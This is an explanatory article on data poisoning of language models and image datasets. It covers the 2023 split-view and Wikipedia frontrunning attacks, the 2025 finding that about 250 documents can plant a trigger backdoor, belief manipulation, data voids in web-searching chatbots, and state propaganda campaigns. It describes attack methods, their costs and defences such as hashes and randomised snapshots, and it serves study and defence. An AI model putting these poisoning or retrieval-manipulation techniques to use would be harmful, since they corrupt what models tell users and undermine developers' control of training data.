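# Data-poisoning research and state campaigns to shape language models' training data

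## How web text reaches a language model and how it can be poisoned

Data poisoning means placing text or images in an AI model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Since 2023, researchers have published experiments showing that attackers can poison the web text used to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Over the same period, investigators have reported that state-linked operators, chiefly Russian ones, are planting articles online that chatbots may learn from or look up. People disagree about whether the research helped these campaigns or only described what anyone with a few websites could already do.

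When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced one such result in October 2025, it conceded that publication might encourage attackers but argued that defenders would gain more. To judge that argument, readers need to know something about what happens to a web page between its publication and a chatbot's answer, because a campaign can fail at many points along the way.

### From a web page to a trained model

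A crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, has to find a web page before the page can influence a model through training. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows by regular crawls. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl took two weeks and saved 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, with about 0.7 billion of the pages at addresses new to the archive. Even a crawl that large misses many pages. A site can improve its chances of being crawled with a sitemap, which lists its pages for crawlers. It can also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but they are free to ignore it.

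Common Crawl's crawler saves a page's raw code without running its scripts, so it misses any text that a script loads. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an Atlantic Council group that tracks influence operations, audited Common Crawl's archive in April 2026. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline*, describes a set of Chinese-linked news sites whose articles appear only after a browser runs a script. The archive held those pages without the articles.

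If the page's code contains the text of the bridge article, extraction software removes the menus, footers and advertising and keeps the main text. It often keeps reader comments too, so a dataset can include words that the page's owner never wrote.

Data curation then removes most documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists how many documents remained after each step for text from 104 Common Crawl releases.

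| Stage in *Olmo 3* | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Extracted web text | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

In the pipeline that *FineWeb2* (2025) started from, the language filter alone removed about 60% of Common Crawl documents and kept the rest as English. *FineWeb2* built its multilingual dataset from the removed documents, so a Polish or Russian version of the bridge article may drop out of one training set and enter another.

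None of the filters in the table tests whether a claim is true, so a fluent false article about the bridge passes as easily as a fluent true one. A blocklist of web addresses could stop the false article, but only if somebody had listed the site, and the usual lists target spam and pornography. Blocklists also remove relatively few documents. In *CuraWeb* (2026), another English dataset drawn from Common Crawl, removing exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and an extended blocklist then removed another 2.3 billion.

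Removing duplicates limits the effect of mass-produced propaganda more than any quality filter does, though its purpose is efficiency. The Olmo developers kept one document from each group of near-identical ones, including articles that appeared on several domains with different headers and footers. A hundred copies of the bridge article on a hundred sites may therefore be reduced to one, so the number of copies on the web is a poor guide to an article's weight in training.

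Developers make a final selection from the documents that remain. The Olmo developers sorted theirs into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, then dropped weak documents and repeated strong ones. In the example they plot, they removed the bottom 40% of documents and included the top 5% seven times. With academic papers and computer code added, the final mix came to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

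Fewer than 4% of the original documents remained by the last row of the table. A single new article has better odds than that, since many of the lost documents were repeat captures of pages that survived. Still, as DFRLab itself cautions, a page's presence in Common Crawl is weak evidence that it is in a model's training data.

In pretraining, the next stage, the model goes through the mix predicting each next token. Each error leads to small adjustments in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The bridge article leaves only small changes spread across those numbers, not a stored copy. The result is a base model, which continues text well but is awkward to talk to. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and safety rules, using much smaller sets of examples that developers choose more carefully.

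Post-training can remove what a model learned earlier, though how thoroughly is unsettled. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, including one that biased the models toward chosen products and false facts. The fourth, meant to switch off safety rules, did not last. By contrast, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that post-training erased most of a planted brand preference in models of around a billion parameters, but less of it in smaller ones.

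### Retrieval

The bridge article can also reach a reader through retrieval, because many chatbots search the web while they answer. The system writes search queries, fetches some of the pages that come back, adds their text to the model's input, and has the model compose a reply, often with links. The retrieved text affects that reply but does not change the model's weights.

Retrieval can get new text to a model much faster than training can. The web text in *Olmo 3* stops at the end of 2024, about a year before the report on the models came out, whereas a chatbot with web search can quote an article soon after a search engine lists it. The article doesn't have to pass the training filters, but it has to rank well, and the model has to prefer it to the other search results. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave conflicting documents to 13 models whose weights anyone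 can download. The models tended to prefer information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but simply repeating a claim from the less credible sources could reverse this preference.

The two routes also differ in how easily a developer can close them. Once a developer knows that a site is a propaganda outlet, it can easily block the domain from retrieval, which removes the site from the next answer, and leave it out of the next training set. Models that have already learned from the site are harder to fix. DFRLab says the only remedy for them is a full and very expensive retrain.

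Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a model to switch from English to German when it encountered a planted phrase. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior, but such repair may be incomplete. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false capital cities and then on the true ones. The models gave correct answers again, but their choices in a guessing game that depended on those answers did not recover.

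This difference matters when interpreting evidence about campaigns such as the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites. A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have learned it in training or retrieved it from the web while answering, and the reply alone often does not show which.

### Backdoors and belief manipulation

Data poisoning concerns the training route, and attackers can use it for two quite different ends.

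A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. For example, an attacker might publish pages in which the phrase "velvet harbour nine" always comes just before a run of garbled characters. A model trained on these pages would answer normally until somebody typed the phrase, and then it would produce garbled text. Ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor because testers do not know the trigger phrase.

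Belief manipulation needs no trigger. If a batch of articles asserts that the defenders of a railway bridge blew it up themselves, a model trained on them may repeat the story to anybody who asks what happened. A tester can find the story by asking about the bridge, but it also reaches every user interested in the subject, which is what a propagandist wants. However, the best-known result on how little poison an attacker needs, the 2025 finding about 250 documents, concerns a backdoor.

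Tian and Rizoiu show that real social media posts can manipulate a model's beliefs. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, a model asserted that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions did not mention arson. However, the posts made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training, a share that no campaign could hope to reach across the whole web.

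The two kinds of poison also differ in how often they survive data processing. Some developers now have a language model rephrase web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues put planted text through such a step, about two-thirds of the claims that one brand was better than another survived, compared with roughly 1% of the garbled strings. Propaganda written as normal prose is harder to remove than the odd-looking text that many backdoors depend on.

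Once the poisoned text is in the training set, the backdoor now has the advantage over the false story about the bridge. A model learns which words tend to follow which. If "velvet harbour nine" appears only on the attacker's pages, the model learns only the attacker's continuation, and adding a billion clean pages doesn't change that because none of them contains the phrase. But news agencies, officials, witnesses and encyclopedias have all written about the bridge, and each of their accounts makes the model less likely to repeat the false one.

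Training does not favour the truth as such. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49%, so the model did not favour the correct solution. These were tiny models doing algebra, and war news is far messier. But a coordinated campaign resembles the consistent rule much more than random error, so any protection against it probably comes mainly from the amount of competing text.

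*Layer of Truth* (2025) reports experiments that continued the training of existing models on mixtures of true and false statements. Answers moved steadily from correct to false as the share of false statements rose, and when that share was 90% or more, over 55% of answers were the planted ones. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, so obscurity by itself may not make a fact easy to overwrite.

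### Data voids

Some subjects have little competing text. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) used the term "data void" for search terms with little relevant material, or only bad material, so that a search returns whatever an interested party has published. Their mildest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, Texas, a place of about 500 people. Searches for it returned mostly automatically generated pages, and one determined person could easily have changed the results.

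News can suddenly create a data void, when many people start searching for a term that few reliable pages cover. Hardly anybody had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. In the first hours, people with a political motive falsely linked the town's name to the left-wing movement Antifa, and the link reached the front page of search results before reliable reporting could displace it. Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting such pages does not solve the problem because new ones replace them, so somebody has to publish good material on the subject.

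Chatbots with web search inherit this weakness. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, set up 56 data voids, published a single page in each and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in the response in 31% of conditions, and in 42% when its host site was reasonably visible to search engines. When a chatbot used or cited the page, it added a warning only about a quarter of the time. Every question contained the terms of the void, so the figures describe users who have already been steered toward the subject. They also cover only retrieval.

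The same scarcity could matter in training. Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could more easily saturate the web text of a language with few pages, which would put developers of non-English models at greater risk.

### Shares and counts

Researchers state the size of a poisoning attack in two ways, and the choice affects how alarming it sounds. Zhang and colleagues stated it as a share of all training tokens, 0.1%. For a training set of one trillion tokens, that is a billion poisoned tokens, or about 600,000 documents at 1,680 tokens each, the average length of the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. For a mix the size of Olmo 3's, it would be 3.5 million documents. Bigger models look safer when the attack is measured as a share, because the attacker has to write more.

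If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a training set of any size, an attacker needs no more of them as training sets grow, even though they make up a smaller share of the text. Those documents hold 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained and 0.00016% for the largest.

Neither figure is much use for judging belief manipulation unless we also know how much other text on the subject the training set contains. If 250 false articles about the bridge are added to a training set that holds 1,000 accurate ones of similar length, they make up a fifth of the text about it. With 100,000 accurate articles, they make up a quarter of one percent. Their share of the whole training set is the same tiny fraction in both cases.

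These counts include only documents that make it through crawling and curation, and an attacker on the open web cannot be sure that any page will. Anthropic defended publishing by arguing that getting a page into the training set is the harder part, and that an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could always make that page longer.

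## The 2023 demonstration that web-scale datasets can be poisoned cheaply

To poison a model, an attacker must first get material into its training data, a step that researchers had mostly skipped before 2023. In February 2023, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) described two ways to do this with little money or skill, and estimated how much data an attacker could reach with each. Its nine authors worked at Google, ETH Zurich, Nvidia and Robust Intelligence. The final version appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

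Hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. They studied how much harm this would do, whether anyone would notice, how to defend against it and how to get past the defence. Some found that poisoning as little as one example in 100,000 was enough for certain attacks. But these papers did not explain how an attacker could place those examples without guessing which parts of the web a developer would collect. In slides for a talk on the work, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning and "almost no 'real' attacks". The paper gives this missing step as one explanation for the lack of real attacks.

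"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", by Carlini and colleagues, describes two attacks that exploit how people share large datasets. Split-view poisoning targets datasets shared as lists of web addresses, whose contents each user has to download. Frontrunning poisoning targets datasets shared as snapshots, which are stored copies of one or many sites at a particular time. Government security guidance has since used both terms.

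### Split-view poisoning

LAION-400M, a dataset from the German non-profit LAION, is a list of about 400 million captions, each paired with the web address of an image. It does not include the images themselves. The images for LAION's larger dataset, LAION-5B, would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy concerns also discourage dataset makers from distributing copies. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset therefore downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after LAION compiled the list.

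Suppose one entry points to a photograph on a bakery's website, with the caption "fresh apple tart". The bakery closes and stops paying for its domain name, and somebody else buys it and puts a different picture at the old address. The list has not changed, but everybody who downloads the dataset from then on gets the new picture with the old caption. This is called "split-view" because the people who train on the dataset see a different version from the one its makers saw.

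Someone who buys an expired domain that hosted images in a dataset knows which images developers will try to collect, because the list of URLs is public. The buyer doesn't have to guess when they will download them, because a replacement picture can stay in place for as long as the buyer renews the domain. The buyer cannot change the captions or affect anyone who has already downloaded the images. Criminals were already buying expired domains to spread malware or take over email accounts, and Carlini and colleagues applied the same method to training data.

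To find out how many images were exposed, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar was selling it directly. They excluded domains held by speculators, since buying those is slow and expensive. The figures in the last two columns of the table are therefore minimums.

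| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
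| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

The download figure for Conceptual 12M comes from the first version of the paper because the final version leaves it blank. The text of the final version also gives a higher range for what $1,000 would buy, 0.02% to 0.79%, but those numbers match the first version's $10,000 column, so the lower figures in the table are safer to use.

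In the paper's best-known example, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images, enough for many earlier poisoning attacks. Older datasets look more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but some are very small. The exposed 0.32% of PubFig is fewer than 200 photographs.

A dataset can be vulnerable on the day it is released. Carlini and colleagues were still working on the paper when COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, and they checked it the same day. Domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total hosted 0.1% of its images. The makers had spent nearly a year collecting the dataset, and some of the websites had disappeared by then.

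The attack works only if people still download the images, so for each dataset the researchers bought six expired domains, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, including traffic from search engines and other crawlers. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the six domains, including at least one from each domain, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M, 64 of 2,401 addresses met these criteria.

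The researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, since their method misses anybody who spread a download over several machines. Nobody knows how many of these downloads led to a model that other people used. In the workshop abstract *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini called the attack "trivial" and claimed it could have poisoned the data of anyone who had used LAION-400M in the previous six months. That applies only to people who downloaded the images anew.

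### What 1,000 images changed

Controlling some of the images helps an attacker only if the model learns from them. Earlier researchers had poisoned models trained on 3 million images, and had let the attacker write the captions. LAION-400M is more than 100 times larger, and an attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions already in the dataset. To test whether poisoning would still work, Carlini and colleagues trained a model on their own copy of LAION-400M with poisoned images in it.

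The model was a version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text. For the target word "apple", the researchers found 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on cheap expired domains. They replaced all 1,000 with one unrelated picture, so that the trained model would label that picture an apple. They tried this with ten words and ten pictures, and the model gave six of the pictures the intended wrong label.

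The researchers also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reject ten harmless pictures as sexually explicit. They put each picture in place of 1,000 images that LAION had marked as unsafe, and the attack worked for nine of the ten. Each picture required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for each of the two attacks would have cost less than $1,000.

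These are strong results for so little poison, but they come from a single training run that included all 20 targets, because training such a model repeatedly is expensive. Each attack was also meant to change only how the model treated one picture, a much narrower goal than changing what a chatbot tells people about a war.

Split-view poisoning is also less of a threat to text than to images. Developers of language models usually start from stored copies such as Common Crawl's archive, and buying a domain today does not change what the crawler saved last year. Poisoning text depends more on when the snapshot is taken.

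### The search for real attacks

People could have been buying these domains for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of this by searching for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images.

In Conceptual Captions 3M, for which the researchers had the original images, one domain fitted the description. A speculator had bought it, and it returned an advertisement in place of every picture. A stricter comparison turned up two more candidates, but their owners had let the registrations lapse and then renewed them.

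LAION-400M was harder to check because about 183 million of its images, on 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains, had changed between its release in 2021 and August 2022. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. This is reasonable evidence against a large attack but weaker evidence against a small one, since 1,000 poisoned images would be easy to miss among 183 million harmless changes. The search also covered only two datasets and only attacks that relied on buying domains.

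The researchers kept their work harmless. Their domains returned a "not found" error for every image, so downloading software skipped those entries. A notice on each home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody accepted. The researchers poisoned only a private copy of LAION-400M, and they never edited Wikipedia, which their other attack would have targeted.

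### Frontrunning Wikipedia's snapshots

Many language models are trained partly on Wikipedia. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 language model, and about 1.5% of the Pile, a later, more varied dataset. Anyone can edit most articles, but volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, so an attacker who makes a false edit at a random moment is unlikely to affect a training set.

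Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl its live site. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, publishes snapshots instead, and at the time of the study it copied the English edition twice a month. The copying took nearly a day and went through the articles in a regular, documented order, so an attacker could estimate when a given article would be copied and make a false edit shortly beforehand. Even if editors removed the edit from the live article ten minutes later, the snapshot would keep it permanently. Carlini and colleagues called this attack frontrunning, after the financial practice of trading just ahead of an order that one knows is coming.

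An attacker's edit fails if it comes after the system has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer undoes it before the copy is made. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers compared past snapshots with Wikipedia's public record of edits and checked how accurately an attacker could have predicted when each article was copied. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes. The researchers also measured how long unwanted edits survived, and found that about 32% of those made from January 2021 to June 2022 and later reversed had lasted more than an hour.

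"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that if an attacker edited every English Wikipedia article once, 6.5% of the malicious edits would end up in a given snapshot. The figure does not measure how much of the snapshot's text would be false. An attacker targeting a single article would have about a one in fifteen chance of success per attempt.

Carlini and colleagues expect real attackers to have less success than they estimated. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks the addresses of vandals, so nobody could alter thousands of articles in a day without interference. The researchers also chose the best timing with hindsight, which an attacker could not do, though they think more historical data would largely make up for this. But some of their assumptions favour the defenders. Where they could not determine a copying time, they assumed the one worse for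 the attacker, and they allowed only one attempt per article. They also measured how long edits last using only edits that somebody reversed, and a plausible false sentence in an article that gets little attention might last much longer.

The same analysis of 35 other languages estimated that an attacker could have poisoned between 0.95% and 25.3% of Wikipedia articles, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of those languages, the share was higher than in English. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so their copying times are easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, because other good text is scarce. As with English, the researchers consider rates this high unlikely in practice.

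False edits can spread from a Wikipedia snapshot to databases built from it. In the first version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues give the example of DBpedia, a database that its makers extract from Wikipedia snapshots so people can ask questions such as which politicians were gang members. One well-timed edit could add an innocent politician to the answer. Because such databases are updated infrequently, the error could remain there for months after Wikipedia's editors had removed it from the site.

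### File hashes and what they cost

Dataset makers can prevent split-view poisoning with standard cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel of an image gives a completely different code. If the list includes the hash of every original image, downloading software can compute the hash of each file it receives and discard any that don't match.

Only two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had hashes when the study began, and few people were using the hashes. The researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them.

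The researchers wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets, the four from LAION and the two Conceptual Captions collections, now have SHA-256 hashes of their images, which is a good response to a disclosure made to volunteer projects and research groups. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

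Hash checks also reject harmless changes, and websites often resize, recompress or watermark their images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. A user who checked the hashes would lose 1.8 million working images, nearly all of them presumably harmless, to guard against poisoning that may not have occurred. COYO-700M comes with a looser type of hash that tolerates small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match it.

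Checking downloaded images has stayed optional. The check is off by default in img2dataset, according to a 2025 copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The instructions suggest the check to users who want to be "extra safe" and warn that it also rejects some good images.

Three more image datasets, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came out in 2023 after the paper was public, and none had hashes. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of their images were already on expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought enough domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset.

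The conference's reviewers accepted the paper and valued its measurements, but they counted the simplicity of the remedy against it. They objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so exposes no fundamental flaw in established security. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. They compared the attack with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a website's database through an ordinary form. Programmers have long known how to prevent SQL injection, but it still causes harm because many don't bother. The researchers have the stronger argument about practical risk, and the three later datasets support it. The reviewers are right, though, that the paper contains little new about security technique, since a competent attacker could have worked out the domain purchase without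 it.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2024) explains that it had already computed hashes for the whole dataset in early 2023 because of the poisoning study. It compared these hashes with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open the images. LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

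LAION says the hashes also prevent unknown images from entering a training set assembled from the links, but this is true only if users turn the check on. LAION describes the hashes as MD5 and SHA1, which are older types than the SHA-256 that the paper reports.

### Delayed and randomised snapshots

Hashes don't prevent frontrunning, because the false text is already in the official snapshot when the hash is computed. Carlini and colleagues instead suggested two changes to Wikimedia's snapshot procedure.

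One defense was to copy Wikipedia's articles in random order, so that an attacker could not tell when a particular page would be copied and would have to keep a false edit in place all day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. The researchers calculated that spreading the copying evenly over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of articles from a single edit. An attacker with many accounts could weaken this protection by restoring the edit each time somebody removed it.

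The other defense was to hold back each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors made about half of their eventual reversals within five minutes and about 90% within a day. A one-day delay would therefore cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth. It would help less in languages with few editors, and hardly at all against changes too subtle for a reader to notice.

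Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The foundation has since rebuilt its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, records a January 2026 decision to publish a new series of exports and stop the mid-month snapshots. A related entry, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, gives the purpose as guaranteeing a level of service. Neither entry mentions poisoning, a random order or a delay for corrections.

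The change may still help a little. Monthly snapshots give an attacker about half as many chances a year, and methods for predicting the old system's copying times may not work on the new one. The foundation's download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, now directs users to the new exports. But the foundation's engineers have no plan to retire the old system's file of current articles, which is the natural choice for anyone building a text dataset.

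The new exports also come with SHA-256 checksums, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. Users can use these to confirm that a file arrived undamaged, but not to detect false sentences that were already in an article when Wikimedia made the export.

### Common Crawl has no trusted original

The remedy for image lists relies on the dataset's makers, who saw the original pictures and can record what they looked like, and the remedy for Wikipedia relies on editors who recognise vandalism. Carlini and colleagues admit that Common Crawl has neither a trusted "golden" copy of the web to compare pages with nor anyone to review changes. Pages also change so much for ordinary reasons that a large change is no sign of an attack. The researchers describe any notion of which domains to trust as "ad-hoc at best".

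An attacker could therefore combine features of both attacks. An attacker who bought an expired domain that Common Crawl had visited before could expect the crawler to return and save the new content. The crawler could also follow links from that domain to other pages the attacker controlled. No moderator would remove the pages, so they could appear in every later crawl for as long as the attacker kept paying for the domain. The researchers described this attack in the first version of the paper but did not carry it out, for ethical reasons.

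They also pointed out that data curation can make a small amount of poison more potent. Filters discard most of what an attacker publishes, but they also discard most of the competing text, so any poison that survives makes up a larger share of the dataset. A megabyte of text, about the length of a long novel, would be 2.5 billionths of one Common Crawl release. If it survived the filtering for CC-100, a multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl, it would be about 12 millionths of the English portion, a share nearly 5,000 times larger. It would be 9.1% of the portion for Oromo, which has tens of millions of speakers in Ethiopia and Kenya.

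Carlini and colleagues sketch only one general defence, consensus, in which a developer could accept a caption for an image only if the same pairing appears on many different websites. This would stop someone who had bought a handful of old domains, but it would be less useful against an organisation that can publish the same material on hundreds of sites. Applying it to news text would also conflict with the removal of duplicates. Carlini and colleagues left the problem to future work.

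## The 2025 finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Carlini and colleagues estimated how much of a dataset an attacker could poison, but not how much poisoned text it takes to change a language model's behaviour. Until late 2025, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, and so would have to write more poisoned text for larger models, which are trained on more text.

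A widely used rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, calls for about 20 training tokens per model parameter (or weight). A model with 13 billion parameters would then train on 260 billion tokens. To supply 0.1% of them, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

### Poisoning 0.1% of the training text

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran the first test of whether poison from pretraining survives post-training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The poison made up 0.1% of this data and was written as conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers then trained the models to be helpful and safe, using examples that contained no poison.

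The most successful attack was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. After post-training, some poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger and behaved normally on the rest. A second backdoor made models repeat their prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more text this way than clean models did when given a handwritten prompt designed to extract it.

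A third backdoor was meant to make the models obey harmful requests, but safety training overwrote it. The trigger still often made the replies incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggested that their models, which had only about 5% of the training that full models of this type receive, might have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern.

The remaining attack, belief manipulation, had no trigger. The researchers chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California, and wrote 50 questions about each. They used 40 of each set of questions in the poison and kept ten for testing. The poisoned models consistently favored the attacker's answers, including the false ones. However, the test only compared the probabilities a model gave to two prepared answers, so it does not show how often the model would have given the false one in its own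 answers. The dose was also large, about a million tokens per comparison if the researchers divided the poison evenly.

Zhang and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish attack. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still survived post-training at 0.001%. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant a million tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the attack depended on the share of poisoned data or the amount.

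They also argued that an attacker could realistically reach 0.1%. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they used, and they cited the 2023 study as showing that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, or 0.27% of all the training text. This figure is too high, because 6.5% is the share of malicious edits that reach a snapshot, not the share of Wikipedia's text that would be false. Wikipedia's share of training data has also shrunk, to 0.067% of the documents in the newer dataset that Graf and colleagues examined.

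### The 72 training runs

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested poisoning with a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random.

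That makes 12 combinations of model size and poison. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more text from the effect of a larger model, which added another 12. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, because chance affects the result of any training run, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was the gibberish attack from the 2024 study. Each poisoned document began with a short passage of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger keyword and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this attack partly because they could test for it in a base model, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured after further training.

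The researchers detected gibberish automatically by measuring perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 20 means that each token is about as hard for a language model to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than fluent writing. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

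The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, where the average increase by the end of training was more than 200. The table gives approximate results for 250 documents, with the last two columns taken from Anthropic's published graphs.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Progress through training when gibberish began | Increase in perplexity near the end |
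|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

The smallest model's backdoor appeared last and was the weakest, even though poison made up a share of its training data more than 20 times that of the largest model. If clean text diluted the poison, the smallest model should have been the easiest to poison. With 500 poisoned documents, the differences almost disappeared, and all four model sizes ended with increases of between about 355 and 460.

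The widely cited figure of 250 is approximate. It was the middle of the three amounts tested, and the real threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250. In the graphs, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250. A different trigger or a different kind of gibberish might change these figures.

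Souly and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the near-constant count. More clean text might dilute the poison somewhat, but larger models learn more from each example, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. The runs with half and double the usual text suggest that dilution was weak anyway. For each of the two smaller models, gibberish began after about the same number of poisoned documents, even though the largest training set was four times the size of the smallest. This would be expected if none of the clean pages contains the trigger, as with "velvet harbour nine".

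### Other mixtures, and poison in fine-tuning

The researchers checked the result with a different backdoor, the one that switches a model from English to German. Full training runs are expensive, so they took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on mixtures with between 0.1% and 5% poison. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the percentage of poison. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. They suspect that the number of separate adjustments matters, but did not test this.

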